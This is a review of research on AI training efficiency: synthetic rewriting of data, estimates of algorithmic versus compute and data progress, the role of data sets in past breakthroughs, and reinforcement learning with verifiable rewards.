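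A more common approach is to have a model rewrite real documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again used 200 million tokens and a 300-million-parameter model, and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each web page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. The loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, a 1.48-fold data saving, and then levelled off. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the saving to 1.64-fold. Inserting generated explanations of how each part of a page leads to the next raised it to 1.80-fold.

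Llama had trained on trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have leaked into the rewritten pages. A developer who had only 200 million tokens could not train such a rewriter. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 project called BeyondWeb, in which increasing a rewriter's size beyond about 3 billion parameters brought little further benefit, and a rewriter's test scores were a poor guide to the value of its text. This is some evidence that borrowed knowledge was not the main source of the benefit, since more knowledgeable rewriters should otherwise have done better.

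Roberts and colleagues tested more directly whether rewriting gets more out of a fixed stock of text. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the pages and the rewritten versions. The only outside help was a set of 1,000 documents, rewritten by a stronger model, that taught the rewriter to follow instructions. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the mixture gave a lower loss than the best result from repeating the original pages alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew. Repetition alone was still better on question answering when the budget was small. This is the cleanest evidence so far that rewriting helps, although they compared it with repetition and not with ensembles.

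How much real text to keep depends on the situation. In a 2025 study, Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models and found that the best mixtures contained about 30% rewritten text. Models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those trained on natural text.

Researchers disagree about whether paraphrased training text helps large models. Qin and colleagues project that it stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues reply with a 22-billion-parameter model for which rewritten text made up 32% of the training data. Averaged over 16 kinds of text, its prediction error was 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for a model trained only on natural text. It also beat the much smaller model that did the rewriting on 10 of the 16 kinds, after about a tenth of the training compute.

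The breakdown by type of text weakens this reply. Encyclopedia articles, news, scientific papers and general web pages make up eight of the 16 sources but account for only 4% of the improvement. Computer code alone accounts for a third, and social media, forums and mixed collections account for most of the rest. The natural training text consisted of educational web pages, while the rewriter's training data also included a good deal of code. Rewriting seems mainly to have added coverage of types of text that the natural training text lacked.

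Fresh text was also unlimited in the experiment, whereas Qin and colleagues made their projection for a fixed corpus. The 22-billion-parameter model was trained on only three or four tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers use for commercial models. The projection could therefore still be right, though it too extrapolates from models of at most 600 million parameters.

### What the savings cost, and what they buy

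Most of these techniques let a developer use more compute to make up for scarce data. Under the standard recipe, more passes over the data and larger models eventually made the results worse. Stronger weight decay and ensembles made additional compute useful again, so whether it helped depended on the method.

However, the five-model ensemble of Kim and colleagues used a lot of compute, roughly 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP if each model made 16 passes through the data, as their rule for ensembles implies. That is about 11,000 times the compute of an ordinary single-pass run on 200 million tokens with the standard ratio of data to model size. An ensemble scaled up in the same proportions for Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take 7.6 × 10^29 FLOP, about 1,500 times the largest known training run. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers could reach that in four to five years. They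 could adopt parts of the recipe sooner, since changing the weight decay takes no extra compute beyond the search for the right value.

A fivefold saving would also be used up in just under two years if training sets kept growing 2.4 times a year, and it would be only a small step towards the sample efficiency of human learners. To keep pace with such growth, researchers would have to keep finding new savings that combine with the old ones. Rewriting improved ensembles further, but training on a model's own output did not. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which studies an extra training stage before the usual one, describes its technique as competing with regularisation and ensembles for the same spare compute. Kim and colleagues are more optimistic. All their techniques date from a time when most machine learning was short of data, and they see the success of such simple ideas as a sign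 that others remain to be found.

It is harder to say whether a lower loss brings new abilities. Qin and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on benchmarks, whether they had learned from fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. This suggests that reaching a given loss through better methods is as useful as reaching it with more real data, at least for the skills those benchmarks cover.

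But models this small answer hard questions in mathematics and programming at close to chance. For such tests, the researchers measured how well a model predicted the text of the correct answer, not whether it could produce the answer. None of the experiments with a fixed corpus tested whether a model could acquire a skill that its text does not demonstrate. They mostly measured how well models predict more text of the same kind. A method could make a model predict that text equally well from a fifth of the data without teaching it anything it would not have learned from all of the data.

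## How much of past efficiency gain came from compute, data and algorithms

Experiments with scarce data show how much data a method could save, but not how much improved methods contributed to past progress. To measure this, researchers have analyzed models from the past decade and tried to separate the effect of more compute from everything else. The most quoted result is that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in nine years. Later work suggests that much of this gain depended on compute growing too, and that better data may account for some of the rest.

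### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a developer needs 6 × 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss with an old recipe and 2 × 10^21 with a new one, the gain is 3. If the developer also uses four times the original compute, the new model will be as good as one trained by the old recipe with 12 times the original compute. Researchers call the product of compute and this gain effective compute.

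Because gains multiply, researchers use logarithms to divide the total among them. In the example, extra compute accounts for log 4/log 12, or 56%, of the total, and the new recipe for 44%.

Anything that saves compute counts as a gain, whether it is a new architecture, a better optimiser or a cleaner data set. The example also assumes that the new recipe cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at every scale, and this assumption matters a great deal.

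### A regression on published models

The figure of 22,000 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for more than 400 language models and found enough information on about 231 of them. For each model they needed its size, its amount of training data, its publication date and its loss on one of three standard texts, two of them made from Wikipedia articles. They then took the standard scaling law and let both of its penalties shrink as time passes:

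L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−p(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−q(Y − Y0))

Y is the publication date and Y0 a reference year. The constants p and q set how fast the penalties fall over time when model size and the number of training tokens stay fixed. The researchers compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The version they chose omits E, which they could not estimate precisely from their data.

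With the fitted constants, the number of parameters needed for a given loss halves every (a/p) × ln 2 years, and the number of tokens halves every (b/q) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so its halving rate is the sum of the other two. For example, if the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the tokens every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

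Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their later conference version gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which means that efficiency could have grown anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Extending the central trend over 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold efficiency gain, though later papers often quote it for 2012 to 2023, the full span of the data. Compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of that growth came from compute. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving.

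For particular pairs of models, they also use Shapley values to divide the improvement among its causes. Shapley values average a factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. From a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, larger models account for 49% of the improvement, more data for 32% and better efficiency for 19%. From a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, efficiency accounts for only 7%. Across all the pairs, they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to "compute scaling". Training on more tokens takes more compute, so this figure includes the growth in training data and is not evidence that data quantity mattered little.

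The regression includes no data on methods, so its time trend captures whatever lowers the loss without adding parameters or tokens. Economists often estimate innovation in a similar way, from the growth that measured inputs do not explain. The trend includes the effects of new architectures and optimisers, but also of cleaner training text and perhaps more favourable ways of running the test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better data from better use of data.

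Their fit puts most of the efficiency gain on the data side. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of his own and others' estimates, Anson Ho treats this as weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters. Ho also concedes that his model assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

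### Testing the changes one at a time

If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to find the changes responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, undoing one change at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Their test model had 3.6 million parameters, about one hundred-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1.

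Most changes had little effect on efficiency. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalisation earlier in each layer. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Replacing an older optimiser with a modern one gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. Changing the learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

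The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM architecture with the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9-fold when they compared the complete modern model with the LSTM. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the prediction was 3.55-fold and the measurement 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so a mechanic would overestimate the modern engine's contribution. The measurements are also rough, since reading the gains off individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes 7.9 to 5.9 and 1.33 to 2.7.

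Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies. They assumed gains of 3-fold from better data, about 1.6-fold from better tokenisers and 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These bring the total at small scale to about 76-fold, which leaves a 290-fold gap to the 22,000-fold figure.

To look for the missing gain at larger scales, the researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look directly at any earlier token in its window. The part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformers and C^−0.067 for the LSTMs, where C is training compute.

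Because of that small difference in exponents, an LSTM needs about 24 times more compute (10^(0.093/0.067)) to keep up with a Transformer that gets ten times more. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. Within the experiments, it grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. By contrast, the 2017 Transformer and newer versions improved with compute at almost the same rate.

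The other gain that grows with scale comes from better balancing model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most additional compute for larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should grow as fast as model size. Developers with more compute therefore waste more of it if they follow the 2020 advice.

For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the trend for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at the following gains over an LSTM:

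| Change | Gain | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with model size set by the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is 6.5-fold.

These figures extrapolate the curves by a factor of about 65,000 in compute, since the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual approximation. The final experiments ran for three days on eight graphics processors. If the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP is held fixed, the total falls to 485 when the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860 when it is 25% larger. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave 6,930, about twice the revised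 figure.

The rebalancing gain comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice and then the 2022 advice. For many models, nobody can check whether they did. The calculation also uses the constants published in 2022. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain at that scale is about 2.4-fold instead of 3.7-fold.

Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute over the range tested, but poor evidence of how large the total gain is.

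### How much of the residual is better data

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really improvement in training data. For example, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3 have practically identical architectures and training set-ups, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Beren attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. The main methodological exception is reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, which also depends heavily on data.

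Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments. Distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. But such comparisons usually leave out the teacher's compute, so part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute that others had already used.

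Gundlach and colleagues cannot settle how much of the gain came from better data, because they trained all their models on the same collection of web text. Their figure for data, at most threefold, comes from a study that found most older web data sets to be within threefold of one another. The same study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new data set. Gundlach and colleagues call the threefold figure highly uncertain and leave it out of the 3,360-fold gain they account for. If it were correct, it would make up 11% of the total 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Better data could explain some of the remaining 6.5-fold gain, but so could tokenisers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents.

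Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia and similar text. Training on thousands of worked solutions can greatly raise a model's score on a mathematics exam while hardly helping it predict an encyclopedia article. So better data could be a small part of the 22,000 and still explain most of the improvement in benchmark scores since 2022.

As a direct test, Beren suggested training old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using one public recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data sets from OpenWebText (pages linked from popular Reddit posts) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different data sets are not comparable. With 10^19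 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain.

This supports Beren, but the two gains overlap more than Patel and Han suggest. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Yet the two gains multiply to 44-fold, while the reported gain from changing both is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Measured in logarithms, data accounts for 92% of that 15-fold gain if it improves first and 52% if the recipe improves first. Better data contributes more in either case, though it is hard to say how much more.

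The experiment measured data quality, not quantity. A run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens by the standard ratio of data to model size, and even the 2019 data set has about 9 billion. Most of the later data sets are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, so the gain came largely from better methods of choosing text. Patel and Han point out that each such gain leaves less room for more, since developers can filter a fixed collection only so far. They did not test synthetic data or paid expert work.

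The experiments are again tiny, using about one four-millionth of the compute for Llama 3.1. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they probably benefit more from filtering than large ones. The benchmarks also favour clean English prose. The Pile, a 2020 collection with a lot of code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 data. Patel and Han also doubt that saving compute was the main value of better recipes. Many changes to architecture and training let developers use far more compute without instability or running out of memory, and that benefit cannot show up in a comparison of small models.

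### Estimates from benchmark scores

Benchmarks reflect what users care about better than loss does, but most become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, fitted so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score on the benchmark.

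To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms and data, they assumed that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Llama models. Developers had used the same recipe for every model size within a family, so compute should explain the differences in capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

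Since k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimate. Using only the Llama 2 family gives about 4-fold a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20-fold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The method also assumes that a gain is the same at every scale, which the researchers lacked the data to test.

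In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used a larger sample but mainly one benchmark, the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. They examined how the scores of 809 models from October 2022 through March 2025 varied with compute, release period and developer. They interpreted the effect of release period as progress shared by all developers, the effect of developer as that developer's "secret sauce", and the remaining variation as specific to each model.

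Progress shared across developers raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods. The differences between developers were much larger, up to 61-fold, and so were those between models from the same developer. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last, as the compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold. Technique mattered much more for smaller models, and the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on the exam fell 50-fold.

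Mertens and colleagues use "secret sauce" to include high-quality data sets and teacher models as well as algorithms. Microsoft has the largest developer effect, 60.5-fold, against 2.3-fold for DeepSeek. Microsoft's Phi models are small and trained largely on synthetic data, so much of its apparent efficiency may come from data generated by larger models. The study counts only the compute that went into the small model. The frontier result has a different weakness, since the last top model is GPT-4.5, whose size and training data OpenAI has not published.

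The yearly rates from these studies look broadly similar, but they measure different things:

| Study | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | about 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated from small models, without better data | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
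| Mertens and colleagues | One exam, progress shared by all developers | about 3.4-fold |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57-fold |

(The rate for Mertens and colleagues spreads their 7.5-fold gain over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the two periods.) *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against being reassured by such agreement. For instance, one popular figure of threefold a year concerns the cost of running a model, not training it, and comes mostly from distillation. None of the five studies fully covers post-training. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

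### Gains that exist only at scale

Better data would narrow some of these intervals, but the share of the gain credited to each source could still depend on the order in which the changes were made. Suppose a new architecture multiplies effective compute by 10 at a small amount of compute and by 100 at a thousand times as much. A developer who adopts it and also increases compute a thousandfold gets 100,000 times the effective compute, measured against the old architecture. If the developer changed the architecture first, the architecture contributed a factor of 10, or 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the developer increased compute first, the architecture contributed a factor of 100, or 40%.

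The two orders differ by a factor of 10 that neither the architecture nor the compute would have produced alone. Shapley values split that factor evenly between the two, so the shares add up, but they don't measure what would have happened if either the architecture or the compute had been missing.

For the same reason, the efficiency gained since the LSTM can't be given as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it could be only 20-fold for someone training with 10^16 FLOP. At the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1, their exponents would make the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than 20 times larger than at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, without any new invention. The choice of starting point matters just as much. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but under the paper's assumptions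 it has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer, and so shows no yearly gain.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates from the first version of the estimates that efficiency grew 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the actual path of compute. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have grown 155-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to Transformers. Much of what appears in the regressions as a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be the Transformer's benefit growing as compute increased.

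That account does not easily explain recent progress. As Epoch AI points out, models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than an architecture that needs scale. Gains from data may also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all, and others in which the benefit of mixture of experts grows with compute, to 7-fold or even 20-fold. If both findings hold, Patel and Han's result for small models could reverse at the frontier, where better recipes would be worth more than better-filtered text.

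## Whether AI breakthroughs followed new data or new ideas

Averages over hundreds of models can hide the few breakthroughs that let AI systems do something new. Another way to compare data with methods is to look at what changed shortly before each breakthrough. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, did this in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016) and suggested that a lack of good data sets had held back many breakthroughs.

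### The age of the algorithm and the age of the data

Wissner-Gross took six well-publicised successes and worked out how long the main algorithm and the main data set had each been available.

| Breakthrough | Algorithm and its age | Data set and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
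| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, same year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects in photographs, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, 25 years | ImageNet, 1.5 million labelled images, 4 years |
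| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games, 2 years |

On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old and the data sets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often sit unused in the literature until someone assembles the right data. If so, he argued, prioritizing data sets might bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

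The comparison dates algorithms and data sets differently. It traces each algorithm back to a distant ancestor, and Wissner-Gross describes five of the six systems as using a "variant" of the original. It tends to date data sets by their latest version. Watson's documents count as one year old because they were last updated a year earlier, although Wikipedia dates from 2001. GoogLeNet's own design was new in 2014, and DeepMind first described its version of Q-learning in 2013. With these three dates, the average age is 10.5 years for algorithms and 4.2 years for data sets, so the ratio falls from nearly seven to two and a half.

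Six successes chosen with hindsight also can't show how often a new data set failed to lead to a breakthrough. A list of successes makes any recent ingredient look decisive. Computer chips would probably look as decisive as data sets, since developers tend to run their most ambitious systems on recent hardware. A proper test would list large data sets and new algorithms as they appeared, then count how many of each led to a breakthrough within, say, five years.

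The pattern may also reflect how researchers divided their time. Wissner-Gross complained that attention, funding and promotions had gone more to algorithms than to data sets. If most researchers work on algorithms, a suitable one will usually already exist when the data becomes available, so data will look like the constraint. This imbalance would have been a good reason to build more data sets in 2016, but a weaker one as developers spent more on data.

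Wissner-Gross also predicted that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough, with the right data, for machines to complete standardised exams within a few years. Language models now pass many such exams, but they use far more compute and the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the older LSTM design would have needed hundreds of times more compute at the scale of 2023 models.

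### Four breakthroughs and four sources of data

Jack Morris, a machine learning researcher, extends the argument to language models in *There are no new ideas in AI* (Freethink, 2025). He names four breakthroughs since 2012 and ties each to a kind of data that developers had not used on a large scale before. AlexNet, the program that made deep neural networks popular, learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs. Transformers let developers train models on the text of the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn text predictors into chatbots, added people's judgements of which answers were better. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn from verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that check their output.

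The underlying ideas were much older. Morris traces the training objective of language models to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and their reinforcement learning to methods from 1992. He also argues that if nobody had invented AlexNet or the Transformer, another design might well have learned from the same data. As evidence, he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different architecture, a state-space model, until it roughly matched a Transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that a given data set limits how much any model can learn from it.

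Equal results from two architectures don't establish such a bound, because both results may be equally far below it. For example, the ensembles of Kim and colleagues learned much more from a fixed set of web text than the standard recipe did.

The counterfactual also applies to data. If nobody had built ImageNet, another group might have labelled a million other photographs, since people were posting plenty of them online. Human feedback is an even harder case for Morris, because the method came before the data. He dates the technique to OpenAI's InstructGPT model in 2022, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already used it to train simulated robots in 2017. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT because the training method required ranked answers and no unused stock of them existed.

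### ImageNet before AlexNet

ImageNet makes a better test, because researchers tried several methods on the same data. The annual ImageNet competition began in 2010. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and each program then had five guesses at what a new photograph showed. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed image features and had error rates of 28% and 26%. In 2012, AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, lowered the winning error rate to 15%, while the runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26%.

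For two years, then, every entrant had the data but most lacked the method. The method would probably have achieved much less without the data. Researchers had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since 1989, and AlexNet had 60 million parameters, enough to memorise a small collection of photographs. AlexNet also took most of a week to train on two graphics processors, which researchers had only recently learned to use for this purpose. The main limit on image recognition was plausibly data before ImageNet, and methods between ImageNet and AlexNet.

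### More compute as the rival explanation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, treats compute as the main driver of AI breakthroughs. He argues that researchers have often built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and eventually someone does better with a general method and much more compute, because compute keeps getting cheaper. He identifies search and learning as two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of compute.

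Sutton and Wissner-Gross disagree about why Deep Blue won. Wissner-Gross counts a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games as its key data set. Sutton credits massive search on special hardware and notes that learning played little part in the program. Sutton's explanation is more convincing, because Deep Blue could examine around 200 million positions a second, while the collection of games mainly helped it choose opening moves.

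In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objects to building in human knowledge, not to new methods, and he mentions large training sets only in passing. He says success came when compute was plentiful and somebody had found a good way to use it, so Morris's suggestion that the essay's real message may be indifference to new ideas is doubtful. Sutton also wants systems that can discover things as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have discovered. A model trained on human text arguably belongs to the second group, so the essay only partly supports scaling up language models.

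Go fits his argument best. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaZero, used none and began with the rules and random play. At each turn, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search then explored several hundred continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the results of the search and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next searches better, and the cycle repeated. In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, more than 60 times the number in Deep Blue's collection, and overtook the strongest conventional program.

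Under Wissner-Gross's test, AlphaZero would count as a breakthrough driven by data, because its training games were new while the idea of learning from self-play goes back to a draughts program of the 1950s. This result is odd because AlphaZero generated the games itself, using that method and a great deal of compute. Self-play works so well in chess and Go because the rules are known exactly and determine who has won.

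### How reasoning models turn problems into data

Mathematics and programming offer something similar, since a program can check a final answer or run the code. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a preview of o1, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it. DeepSeek described its own method when it released R1 in January 2025. The model receives a problem and writes, say, 16 solutions, each with a long series of intermediate steps. A program checks the final answers and gives a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. It then scores each solution against the rest of the group:

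A = (r − m)/s

Here r is the reward for the solution, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes tokens in solutions with positive scores more likely and tokens in solutions with negative scores less likely.

One kind of training doesn't require anyone to write out solutions for the model to copy. In one DeepSeek experiment, this training alone raised a model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from about 16% to more than 70%.

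If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in four attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in 16, but one that succeeds once in a thousand has only a 1.6% chance. Earlier models rarely solved hard problems, so training had little to reinforce. This may be why the breakthrough came in 2024, although the learning principle dates from 1992 and collections of mathematics problems with answers had existed for years. If that is right, developers had mainly lacked a good enough pre-trained model, which they eventually got from web text and compute.

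Reinforcement learning is hard to class as data or method because it contains both. People usually supply the problems and a way to check the answers, which are a form of data. The rule for adjusting the model is a method. The attempted solutions are also data, but the model has to use compute to write them. Wissner-Gross counted the Atari games as a data set, although DeepMind's program learned from images it produced by playing them. If every environment counts as new data, no success of reinforcement learning could be evidence against the claim that data drives progress.

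### Whether pre-training stopped paying

Late in 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called data the "fossil fuel" of AI and predicted that pre-training as developers knew it would end. The large models of early 2025 seemed to support his prediction. Morris wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 were only slightly better than their predecessors, and that language models had scored just 5% on a recent mathematics olympiad.

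A broader measure is kinder to GPT-4.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on one scale, building on the 2025 work of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the scores that Epoch AI published in 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
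| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 136.4 to 140.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-4.5 scored almost 9 points higher than GPT-4o, which was released nine months earlier. GPT-4o had scored less than 3 points higher than GPT-4, which came out fourteen months before it. So models without long reasoning were still improving, though better post-training may account for some of the gain. GPT-4.5 looked disappointing largely because o1 was already out and scored 5 points higher. The olympiad result was also soon out of date, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

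Since the first reasoning models, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. This is not a controlled comparison. Epoch AI's series of record-setting models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5, and nobody knows how fast such models would have improved if developers had kept most of their effort on them.

The timing is also weak evidence against the view that reasoning models caused the acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the o1 preview. The exact date may not mean much, since a similar measure from the research organisation METR, based on how long a task AI systems can complete, sped up in October. But other improvements in training may have started to speed up progress before reasoning models did.

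DeepSeek's models come closest to an experiment, because the company kept reusing one pre-trained model. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek made from the same pre-trained model with reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, scored 139.7 a month later. V3.2, which descended from that model with further training on roughly a tenth more text, had reached 146.5 by December 2025. DeepSeek therefore gained about 13 points in a year, close to the pace of the best models, with little growth in pre-training data. Better methods account for only part of the gain, since DeepSeek also built more than 1,800 training environments for V3.2, many of them generated automatically.

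### The market for expert data and environments

Other developers buy much of this material. Forethought recounts reports that OpenAI's "Project Mercury" has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, used to rely on crowds of ordinary workers and now recruits qualified experts to write demonstrations and design RL environments. Mechanize, a start-up, turns existing software into environments. For example, a model might have to reproduce a complex human-written program, a hard task whose result can be checked automatically.

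Developers publish little about what they spend on this. According to press reports in autumn 2025, the bankers earned $150 an hour, and Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

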